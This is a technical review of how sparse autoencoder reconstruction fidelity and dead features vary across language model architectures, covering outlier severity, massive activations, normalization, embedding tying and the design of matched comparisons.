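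The attention sites also differ. Lieberum and colleagues read the heads' outputs before the block's last linear map, while He and colleagues read the output after it. Error also varies with position in the text, and the pattern depends on the site. In Gemma 2 9B, error levels off after about 100 tokens for attention, peaks around the tenth token for feedforward outputs, and keeps rising for longer on the residual stream. The length of the test passages can therefore affect the comparison.

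Variance explained followed yet another pattern, with SAEs on feedforward outputs in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B explaining notably less variance than those at the other two sites. He and colleagues suggest that these layers encode more entangled features. The difference from Gemma 2 could also come from normalization, since Gemma 2's feedforward SAEs read normalized outputs and Qwen3's don't. Massive activations may also raise the scores on Qwen3's residual stream. He and colleagues found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained in Qwen3-1.7B, as one would expect if a few directions held most of the variance. Measuring content FVU at each site would help to separate these explanations.

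### Gemma 2 and sandwich norm

The two Gemma models have the lowest PC1 shares in the main comparison and are the only ones that use sandwich norm. Sandwich norm could plausibly cause the low shares, because its second normalization limits how much one block can write into the residual stream. With unit gains, no coordinate of the normalized output could exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 48 in Gemma 2 2B. Learned gains can raise this limit, so sandwich norm makes massive activations harder to produce but doesn't rule them out.

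Another of Delisle and Tan's experiments fits this account. They took the two early feedforward blocks that wrote most strongly along PC1 and removed the PC1 component from the output of one block at a time. The loss rose by up to 8.3 nats in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 7.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B, but changed by about 0.01 at most in the Gemma models. However, GPT-2 was almost as insensitive as Gemma, even though it uses ordinary pre-norm.

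The low PC1 share depends on which tokens are counted. Without special tokens, PC1 holds 14.9% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 2.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9% in GPT-2. With all tokens included, it holds 77.6% in Gemma 2 2B, close to the 81.9% in Pythia-70M, a pre-norm model. Gemma 3 also normalizes its feedforward outputs, yet the ratios for Gemma Scope 2 imply that PC1 holds at least half of the variance at layers 7 and 13 of Gemma 3 1B, even without special tokens.

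Two sizes of one model family are also little more than a single observation. Besides sandwich norm, Gemma 2 uses GeGLU, tied embeddings and a cap on its output scores, and Google trained both sizes on its own data. Any of these could account for the lower share.

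## Activation outliers and dead features across 454 model layers

Delisle and Tan gave every SAE four features per dimension of the subject model, but SAEs of equal relative width can differ greatly in how many of their features are dead, meaning that they never activate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses on many kinds of model. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Simon, Adams and Zou traced the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across tokens.

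### How a constant offset produces dead features

At the start of training, an SAE's biases are zero and its encoder rows $w_i$ point in random directions. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the score of feature $i$ splits into two terms:

$$z_i=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token, while the second, the signal, varies from token to token. Suppose one dimension always sits near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension has a shift of +10, and one with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10. Encoder rows have length 1, so the signal has a standard deviation of about 1. The first feature therefore has a positive score on practically every token, and the second on practically none. A ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. A feature that is zero on every token receives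 no gradient, so its encoder weights never change.

### From outlier severity to a death rate

The size of the shift relative to the signal depends on outlier severity, $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt d$. Shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across features, and signals have a typical standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across tokens.

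Among $N$ tokens, about one should have a signal more than $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations above zero, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the 100,000 test tokens that Simon and colleagues used, $C\approx4.26$. If a feature's shift is more negative than this largest signal can offset, its score is never positive. The share of such features is

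$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The width $d$ cancels, so the same $\gamma$ gives the same death rate in a narrow model and a wide one.

In a TopK SAE, a feature with positive scores is still dead if it never ranks among the $k$ highest. When $\gamma$ is large, the $k$ features with the largest shifts rank highest on nearly every token. For an SAE with $n$ features, replacing the threshold of zero with the one for the top $k$ gives

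$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac kn\right).$$

This share includes the features whose scores are never positive. With the study's usual settings, $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Score never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

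In the last row, half of the features have a negative shift, and the same 64 features are active on every token. The TopK approximation is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% in the first row is a rough estimate.

The number of working features grows more slowly than the SAE's width. At initialization, with $\gamma=3$ and $k=64$, quadrupling the width from 8,192 to 32,768 features raises the dead share from 84% to 93%. The number of working features therefore less than doubles, from about 1,300 to 2,300.

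### The test on real models

Simon and colleagues first generated synthetic activations with a chosen $\gamma$. The share of dead features rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the ReLU formula matched it closely. They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of SAE features that were dead before training in 454 layers of 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Without fitting anything to the data, they found a rank correlation with $\gamma$ of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

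Each token was normalized with LayerNorm before $\gamma$ was computed. Scaling up one token's activation multiplies all its feature scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which features rank highest, but it inflates $\sigma$ and makes $\gamma$ misleadingly small. In the image model DINOv3-7B, $\gamma$ computed without this normalization was negatively correlated with the death rate across layers (−0.61).

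The ReLU formula overestimates how many features are dead when activations have heavy tails. At layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, not 4.3, so some tokens activated features that the formula counts as dead.

### Recovery during training and mean-centering

Some dead features revive during training, but at very different speeds. With synthetic activations at $\gamma=20$, features that had positive scores but never ranked in the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, as the scores of the active features shrank. Features with only negative scores revived much more slowly, because the SAE's bias must first learn the mean and subtract it. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias had learned about 99% of the mean after 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had learned only 50–70% after two million steps, and 75–90% of features were still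 dead.

At the same $\gamma$, the bias took longer to learn a mean with a larger absolute length, because the size of its updates doesn't grow with the activations. Rescaling activations to a small fixed size before training, as in *Gemma Scope*, should therefore help the bias learn the mean faster, although it leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, did not make the bias learn faster, but at moderate $\gamma$ it helped by keeping more features from dropping below zero during training.

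Mean-centering avoids the wait by setting the bias to the center of the activations from the start. It lowered the initial share of dead features from 83% to almost zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 features.

After centering, 73% of features for Evo1, a DNA model, were still dead at initialization, and about 58% were dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so the features best aligned with those directions fill nearly all the places in the top $k$. Four other models had fewer dead features, with 21–26% dead in their earliest layers after centering.

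PCA whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, brought the initial dead share to zero in all the models. But it also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct, because a direction with a thousandth of another's variance now counts equally in the squared error. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made it easier to detect concepts from SAE features but lowered reconstruction fidelity, so a method that removes dead features can make FVU worse.

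### The language models in the sample

Only 87 of the 454 layers come from models of ordinary text: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and two sizes of ModernBERT, an encoder trained to fill in masked words. Simon and colleagues don't tabulate $\gamma$ for each model, but they give initial death rates for a few layers.

| Subject model | Layer | Dead at initialization, no centering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 3.6% |
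| Pythia-410M | 18 | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 32.7% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 20 | 34.5% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 25 | 51.3% |
| ModernBERT | 16 | 55.1% |
| ModernBERT | 5 | 67.5% |

These layers were chosen for comparisons of centering methods, so they may not be typical of their models. Solving the TopK formula for $\gamma$ gives values between about 1.0 and 2.2. The formula is only approximate in that range, but the values are clearly far below AlphaFold3's value of about 15.

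Death rates vary by family, with Pythia lowest and ModernBERT highest. The type of normalization can't explain this, because all five models apply LayerNorm to the input of each block. ModernBERT differs from the other two families in its gated MLPs, training objective and bidirectional attention, and any of these could matter. The sample has no Llama, Gemma or Qwen model, so it can't be used to compare LayerNorm with RMSNorm, or pre-norm with sandwich norm, in language models.

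Layers of the same model can differ as much as layers of different models. Layer 20 of ModernBERT-Large is within 2 percentage points of layer 11 of GPT-2 but 17 points below layer 25 of ModernBERT-Large. In ESM3, the share of features that were dead after training ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Comparing a single layer from each of two models therefore gives only weak evidence about their architectures.

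High initial death rates also don't always last. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, and for each model they found settings that left no dead features. These results don't suggest that, with a tuned learning rate, dead features would make one model's activations harder to reconstruct than another's.

### Constant offsets and massive activations

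The offsets that raise $\gamma$ occur on nearly every token. Massive activations are also roughly constant, in that their values barely change with the text, but they occur on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in two fixed dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They also typically occur at words with little meaning of their own, such as "of", according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

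A constant offset and a rare spike affect the usual measurements differently, even when they shift the mean activation equally. In hypothetical activations with 100 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding 100 to one dimension on every token raises that dimension's mean to 100. Adding 10,000 to it on one token in 100 gives the same mean.

| Change to one dimension | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ after normalizing each token | PC1 share |
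|---|---|---|---|
| +100 on every token | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| +10,000 on one token in 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99.99% |

The constant offset adds nothing to the variance, so it doesn't change FVU's denominator, but it leaves most features dead at initialization. The massive activation increases the denominator but hardly affects $\gamma$. GPT-2 is a real example of the second pattern. Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of about 97% in its middle layer, and Simon and colleagues put its $\gamma$ below 1.

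Massive activations can still produce dead features if the experimenter subtracts the ordinary mean. In the second row of the table, doing so shifts 99% of the tokens by −100 in a dimension where they had no offset before. This seems to have happened in ModernBERT, where a few tokens with very long activation vectors distort the mean. At layer 16, subtracting the mean raised the initial share of dead features from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, lowered it to zero. A few extreme tokens barely move the median, so it is the safer choice for any model with massive activations.

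RMSNorm models can also have large values on most tokens. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3. In all four, a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream, which they call residual sinks, are much larger than the rest on most tokens. One residual sink in Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423, also has a massive activation at the first token. In gpt-oss, they found residual sinks but no massive activations, so the first can occur without the second.

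Qiu and colleagues averaged absolute values and didn't measure $\gamma$ or train SAEs, so the effect of residual sinks on dead features in these models is unknown. A large value in one dimension doesn't necessarily mean a high $\gamma$. The largest activation they report for Qwen3-Next is 38.5. If one dimension had that value on every token and the other 2,047 dimensions had a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma$ would be about 0.85.

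### The cost in fidelity

Simon and colleagues compare dead features across models but not FVU or loss increase, so their correlations can't show that a higher $\gamma$ leads to worse reconstruction. Centering lowered the reconstruction error about tenfold in one synthetic test at $\gamma=40$, but no text model in the sample appears to have a $\gamma$ anywhere near that high.

Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much dead features increase the error at ordinary sparsity. If 70% of an SAE's 131,072 features were dead and it performed like an SAE with only the remaining 39,000, the normalized error with 32 active features would rise from about 0.42 to 0.47. The true increase could be larger, because at high $\gamma$ many of the surviving features are active on every token, so they take up places in the top $k$ without helping to distinguish tokens.

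An experimenter can compute $\gamma$ from a single batch of activations before training an SAE, so it is a useful warning that some of the SAE's width may be wasted on dead features. It can't be read from the model's configuration file, because it depends on what the model learned and on the layer. Simon and colleagues leave open why $\gamma$ differs between architectures.

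## Separating architecture from training, size and embedding tying

Fidelity scores for different language models sometimes appear in one table, but a difference between them isn't necessarily due to architecture. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists ten SAEs, eight on GPT-2 small and two from *Gemma Scope* on Gemma 2 2B. Relative to zero ablation, the narrowest GPT-2 SAE recovers 91.5% of the loss and the narrower Gemma SAE recovers 98.3%, so the unrecovered share is a fifth as large for Gemma. Leask and colleagues don't attribute this gap to architecture, and their other SAEs show why doing so would be a mistake.

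| Subject model | SAE width | Features per dimension | L0 | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7.1 | 43.4 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 14.2 | 41.5 | 98.5% | 98.2% |

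Most of the gap comes from the width of the SAEs. With eight features per dimension, close to the 7.1 of the narrower Gemma SAE, and with nearly the same L0, the difference shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8. The remaining 1.8 points still have many possible causes:

- The Gemma SAEs use the JumpReLU design, while Leask and colleagues trained theirs with a fixed sparsity penalty.
- The GPT-2 SAEs saw 300 million tokens of OpenWebText in passages of at most 128 tokens. Google used its own data and a different training setup.
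- The GPT-2 SAEs read layer 8 of 12, and the Gemma SAEs read layer 12 of 26.
- Gemma 2 2B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and its developers trained it on different text.
- The choice of baseline matters. With mean ablation, the difference is 3.1 points instead of 1.8.

The two models also differ in normalization type, normalization placement, MLP type and position encoding, so a single comparison can't show how much each of these contributes to the 1.8 points.

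### Normalization and MLP type vary together

A single recipe for all subject models would remove the differences between the SAEs, but not those between the models. GPT-2 and Pythia combine LayerNorm with plain MLPs, while Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMoE combine RMSNorm with gated MLPs. Suppose a researcher trains matched SAEs on all six families and fits

$$\text{FVU}=\beta_0+\beta_N N+\beta_G G,$$

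where $N$ is 1 for RMSNorm and 0 for LayerNorm, and $G$ is 1 for gated MLPs and 0 for plain ones. Since $N=G$ in every family, the equation reduces to

$$\text{FVU}=\beta_0+(\beta_N+\beta_G)\,N.$$

The data determine only the sum of the normalization and gating effects. If FVU is 0.05 higher in the RMSNorm families, RMSNorm may add 0.05 and gating nothing, or gating may add 0.08 while RMSNorm subtracts 0.03. Both explanations fit the data equally well. More families of the same two kinds would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

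The first OLMo models would help separate the effects of gating and normalization because they combine gated MLPs with LayerNorm. If the two effects add up, the difference between OLMo and Pythia estimates the effect of gating, and the difference between Llama and OLMo estimates the effect of normalization. ModernBERT has the same combination as OLMo but a different training objective. Checking whether the effects add up would take a fourth kind of model, with RMSNorm and plain MLPs.

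### Crosscoders on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

One study has trained sparse dictionaries on the first OLMo, though for a different purpose. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to know when language models learn grammatical concepts, so they compared checkpoints saved during the training of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They used crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but encode activations from several checkpoints at once:

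$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}f+b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation of checkpoint $c$ on a given token. All checkpoints share the feature scores $f$, but each has its own decoder. A feature that matters only late in training can therefore have a long decoder vector for the last checkpoint and a short one for the others.

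Bayazit and colleagues used the same settings for all three models: 16,384 features, a middle layer, 400 million tokens, one sparsity penalty and three seeds. But they sampled the text from each model's own training data or, for BLOOM, from a similar mix of languages. The table shows their crosscoders with three checkpoints. The MLP types come from the paper, and the normalization type, LayerNorm for all three, comes from the usual descriptions of the models.

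| Subject model | MLP | Training tokens at each checkpoint | L0 | Loss increase at each checkpoint (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | plain | 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | gated | 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 225 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | plain | 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

Pythia and OLMo are the better-matched pair. Both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and their crosscoders have a similar L0. At the end of training, the loss increase is 0.11 nats lower in OLMo. The difference nearly disappears at 4 billion tokens, where both models also have a checkpoint. The loss increase there is 0.15 to 0.18 nats in Pythia and 0.12 to 0.20 in OLMo, depending on which other checkpoints share the crosscoder. If gating explains the final gap, its effect must appear only later in training. The gap could just as well come from the training text, or from OLMo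 having seen about ten times as many tokens.

BLOOM has the same normalization and MLP type as Pythia, but its final loss increase is 0.32 nats lower, even though its crosscoder uses about half as many active features. This difference is about three times as large as the one between the two models with different MLP types. The 0.32 figure is rough because BLOOM's tokenizer and multilingual text make its nats per token hard to compare with Pythia's. Still, two models can differ by roughly this much for reasons other than normalization type and gating.

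### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

The table also shows that training alone can make the loss increase larger. Checkpoints that share a crosscoder have the same architecture, text, features and L0, but the loss increase grows from 0.03 to 0.54 nats in Pythia and from 0.12 to 0.43 nats in OLMo.

Bayazit and colleagues attribute the low early values to the high loss of the early checkpoints. When a model already predicts poorly, a bad reconstruction raises its loss very little. In Pythia after 128 million tokens, replacing the activations with reconstructions from the crosscoder for two early checkpoints raised the loss by 0.00 nats, which doesn't show that the activations were easy to encode. The same problem affects comparisons between architectures, because a bad reconstruction can raise the loss of a better-trained model more, which may make that model look harder to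 encode.

The later part of training is more relevant for released models, and training longer can evidently change the loss increase a lot or hardly at all. Between 33 billion and 3,048 billion tokens, OLMo's loss increase grew by 0.25 nats in the crosscoder with three checkpoints and by 0.19 nats in a crosscoder with only those two. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, BLOOM's grew by 0.02 and 0.00 nats, respectively.

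A much more drastic comparison is between a trained model and a random one. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and on a copy in which they randomized all weights except the embeddings. They trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features and an expansion factor of 64.

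| Subject model | Explained variance, range over SAEs | Mean | Mean FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, trained | 0.70–0.82 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-70M, randomized | 0.63–0.80 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Mean FVU differed by only 0.04 between the trained Pythia-70M and a version with random weights everywhere except the embeddings, while FVU varied by 0.12 among the SAEs on the trained model alone. A 0.04 difference in FVU between two architectures is therefore no larger than the difference between a working language model and one with random weights outside its embeddings. FVU apparently depends heavily on the text and the token embeddings. Lan and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs on randomized transformers also found interpretable features, though mostly simple ones, such as single-token features.

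The comparison also shows that FVU depends strongly on the recipe. Lan and colleagues' FVUs for the trained Pythia-70M lie between 0.18 and 0.30, at least nine times the 0.020 that Delisle and Tan measured on the middle layer of the same model. Delisle and Tan allowed twice as many active features but gave their SAE far fewer features in total. The gap probably comes mainly from the massive activations at the first tokens of their short passages.

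### Instruction tuning and the training objective

Instruction tuning seems to change fidelity much less. The evidence for Gemma 2 9B is about features rather than reconstruction. Lan and colleagues took released SAEs for layers 9, 20 and 31 of the base and instruction-tuned models and paired features that activate on the same tokens. They used canonical correlation to test whether the paired features have similar geometric arrangements in the two models. Scores were higher for layers at similar depths. In the older Gemma 1 2B, the base and tuned versions scored 0.84 at layer 12, compared with 0.008 for random pairings. Filtering kept about half of the feature pairs in that test and about 22% in the Gemma 2 test, so these scores describe the features that match best.

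In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity directly on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a partly or fully masked text and fills in the gaps over several steps, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model writes from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream, then inserted both kinds into the tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two kinds affected the loss almost equally. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the SAE from the base model did worse, especially on answers that the tuned model had generated itself. Comparisons between architectures can therefore probably mix base and tuned models at middle depth without much harm, but not near the output.

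Dream also allows a comparison of training objectives, because its developers initialized it from Qwen2.5-7B. The two models have the same blocks, normalization and MLPs, but Dream had further training and its tokens can also attend to later ones. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 features on both models, at the same six layers and on the same text. Inserting an SAE into Qwen2.5 raised the loss, as usual, but inserting a very sparse SAE into early layers of Dream lowered it. Wang and colleagues also found this decrease in LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model.

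So a change in training can reverse the sign of the loss increase while the architecture's main components stay the same. Part of the reversal may come from how the loss is measured, because Dream's loss is for predicting masked tokens and Qwen's is for predicting the next token. The study's explained variances can't replace the loss comparison, because Wang and colleagues divide the error by the squared length of the activations instead of their variance. Qwen2.5-7B has massive activations, so either denominator would hide most of the error.

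These contrasts suggest that when two models differ in training, a difference of less than about 0.04 in FVU or 0.2 nats in loss increase is weak evidence for an effect of architecture. The 0.2-nat figure comes from crosscoders, whose losses are not quite on the same scale as those of ordinary SAEs, but most of the differences in the ten-model comparison are well below it. Outside the Pythia family, all the loss increases were within 0.035 nats of one another. The gap in content FVU between Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, about 0.03, is also below 0.04.

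### The effect of model size

The classic evidence on size is Gao and colleagues' 2024 finding that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same error. These models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so they differed mainly in size. No comparison across families is nearly as well controlled. However, OpenAI has not published the models' widths or parameter counts, so nobody outside the company can use the result to correct for size when comparing two other models.

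Delisle and Tan's 2026 measurements allow a rough correction for width. Content FVU rises by about 0.057 per doubling of width from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, but the rise between the two Gemma 2 models works out to only 0.014 per doubling. Size alone could therefore account for a difference of 0.01 to 0.06 between subject models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096. Using models of equal width is safer than applying a correction.

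Part of this trend may come from holding L0 fixed. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 in an SAE with 131,072 features lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.37, nearly as much as Pythia's content FVU rises when the width doubles. If L0 had grown in proportion to width, the Pythia trend might have been much flatter. But it isn't obvious that L0 should grow this way, because a model twice as wide may distinguish more concepts overall without using twice as many on each token. Comparisons across widths should therefore report results for both a fixed L0 and a fixed ratio of L0 to width.

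### Tied and untied embeddings

Tying most directly affects the input and output ends of a model. Let $E_a$ be the vector that embeds token $a$, and $U_a$ the vector that scores $a$ as the next token. If we ignore the final normalization, the score of $a$ is $U_a\cdot x$. In a tied model, $U_a=E_a$.

The residual stream starts as the embedding $E_a$ of the current token $a$, and under pre-norm the skip path carries a copy of it to the end. In a tied model, this copy adds $E_a\cdot E_a=\lVert E_a\rVert^2$ to the current token's score. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so later blocks have to cancel this contribution. An untied model can avoid the problem by learning an unembedding vector $U_a$ that is perpendicular to $E_a$ or points away from it.

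Suppose an SAE near the output makes the copy of $E_a$ 10% too long but reconstructs everything else correctly. If $E_a$ has length 2, the score of $a$ in a tied model rises by $0.1\times4=0.4$, which multiplies the odds of $a$ by about 1.5. In an untied model with $U_a$ perpendicular to $E_a$, the score doesn't change. At equal FVU, errors of this kind should therefore raise the loss more in tied models, by an amount that depends on how much of the embedding is left in the late layers.

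The algebra does not show whether tying makes early-layer activations easier or harder for an SAE to encode. These activations consist mostly of token embeddings, and tying changes how the embeddings are trained. An untied input vector changes mainly when its token occurs in the text, while a tied one also receives a gradient from every next-token prediction. Rare tokens should hardly matter, because they contribute little to FVU.

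Some families tie embeddings only in their smaller models, so comparing models within a family doesn't separate the effect of tying from that of size. In Qwen3, He and colleagues' SAEs cover only the 1.7B and 4B models, which are both tied. Qwen-Scope covers the tied Qwen3-1.7B and the untied Qwen3-8B, but the 8B model is twice as wide. Going by the trends in Pythia and Gemma 2, the extra width could raise content FVU by between 0.014 and 0.057. An effect of tying smaller than the difference between these two figures, about 0.04, would be impossible to detect. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same width and different tying, but the first is dense and the second is a mixture-of-experts model.

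The most informative existing pair is GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Both have a width of 768, LayerNorm and plain MLPs, but only GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. Their content FVUs in Delisle and Tan's comparison are almost the same, so tying has little effect on content FVU at middle depth unless other differences between the models cancel it out. The loss increase was about half as large in GPT-2, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about late layers. But the models also differ in training data, position encoding and the arrangement of attention and MLP, and the SAEs were trained on a middle layer, where that argument is weakest.

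None of the SAE collections discussed so far contains two models that differ only in embedding tying. A direct test would require training a small model twice, once with tying and once without. The untied model would still be larger. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, a separate output matrix adds 38.6 million parameters, nearly the whole difference in parameter count between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It would be better to keep the blocks identical and accept the larger size, since shrinking the blocks would also alter the activations.

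### A matched comparison, step by step

An experimenter needs models with all four combinations of normalization and gating to separate their effects. The following procedure uses small models trained for the purpose, but most of it also applies to released models.

1. Train four language models: LayerNorm with plain MLPs, LayerNorm with gated MLPs, RMSNorm with plain MLPs, and RMSNorm with gated MLPs. Use the same data in the same order, the same token budget, tokenizer, width, depth, position encoding and tying. A gated block has three weight matrices instead of two, so reduce its hidden width by a third to keep the parameter count equal. Train each model from at least two seeds, because differences between seeds show how much fidelity varies without any change in architecture.
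2. Record activations from the residual stream on the same held-out text, cut into passages of equal length. Use the same relative depths in every model, for example 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the layers. For released models, repeat the measurements on a second kind of text, since one model may have seen more text like the first.
3. Mark first positions, special tokens and tokens with extremely long activations. Train the SAEs without them, and keep the original activations at these positions when measuring the loss increase. Report what share of tokens this affects, and give the results with all tokens included as a second set of scores.
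4. Center the activations on their geometric median and rescale them to a mean squared norm of 1. Set the SAE's width to a fixed multiple of the model's width, such as 16.
5. Train TopK SAEs at several values of L0, for example 32, 64 and 128, and compare the whole curves. If the subject models have different widths, add a series in which L0 is 1%, 2% and 4% of the width. This means 20, 41 and 82 active features at a width of 2,048, and 41, 82 and 164 at a width of 4,096.
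6. Train every SAE from several seeds, with a token budget that is long enough for the widest one to converge.
7. Report content FVU, PC1 share and loss increase, together with the subject model's original loss. If the tokenizers differ, convert the loss to nats per byte.

Training SAEs on equal numbers of tokens can put the one on a wider subject model at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features, and that the largest learning rate at which training converges shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. At a fixed expansion factor, doubling the subject model's width doubles $n$, so the SAE needs 52–57% more tokens. If a short budget stops both SAEs early, the one on the wider model will be further from convergence, and that model's activations will look harder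 to encode than they are.

Experimenters can also express the loss with the SAE inserted as the amount of training compute that would reach the same loss, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. For four models trained on the same data, the saved checkpoints provide the required curve of loss against compute without further training. If inserting an SAE raises a model's loss to its level after 30% of training, that percentage is easier to compare across architectures than a number of nats.

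Seeds matter because the differences may be small. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, each from three seeds, and scored them with 34 metrics. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven metrics, including all four that measure reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Different metrics' rankings of similar SAEs were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. Adding interpretability scores to a comparison of this kind would therefore create many more chances of finding a spurious difference.

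Chanin also gives a formula for the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level. With a standard deviation $s$ estimated from five runs, it is

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt2\approx3.93\,s.$$

He applies it to repeated scoring of one SAE, but it also works for training seeds. If content FVU has a standard deviation of 0.003 between seeds, two single runs have to differ by about 0.012, while two five-run averages have to differ by only about 0.005. The subject models need to be replicated too, because a hundred SAEs trained on one RMSNorm model still provide only one observation of an RMSNorm model.

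With all four combinations, separating the effects takes only subtraction. Suppose the average content FVUs are as follows:

| | Plain MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| RMSNorm | 0.203 | 0.223 |

Gating adds 0.020 with either normalization, and RMSNorm adds 0.003 with either type of MLP, so the effects are additive. If differences below 0.005 could be due to seeds, only the effect of gating is established. Someone who compared only the two usual combinations, LayerNorm with an ungated MLP (0.200) and RMSNorm with a gated one (0.223), could attribute the difference of 0.023 to either component.

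## Experiments that change or remove normalization

Researchers can isolate the effect of normalization by training matched models from scratch, or by changing the normalization of a single model while keeping its data, size and feedforward blocks the same. They have taken the second approach with GPT-2, by removing LayerNorm after training, and with a Llama-style model, by training it several times with different normalization. A third experiment leaves the language model unchanged and adapts the SAE to blocks that receive normalized activations.

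### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Dividing by the standard deviation is the only nonlinear step in LayerNorm. The mean subtraction, the gain and the bias are all linear or constant, so an experimenter can fold them into the neighbouring weights. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the division in GPT-2 small with division by a constant:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot g+b.$$

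Here $\mu$ is still the mean of the token's own coordinates, but $\bar\sigma$ is an average standard deviation over many tokens. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore made it gradually while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. His best run went as follows:

1. Fine-tune for 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
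2. Replace the LayerNorm before each feedforward block, one layer every 20 steps.
3. Do the same for the LayerNorm that feeds the queries and keys in attention, then for the one that feeds the values, which is more sensitive.
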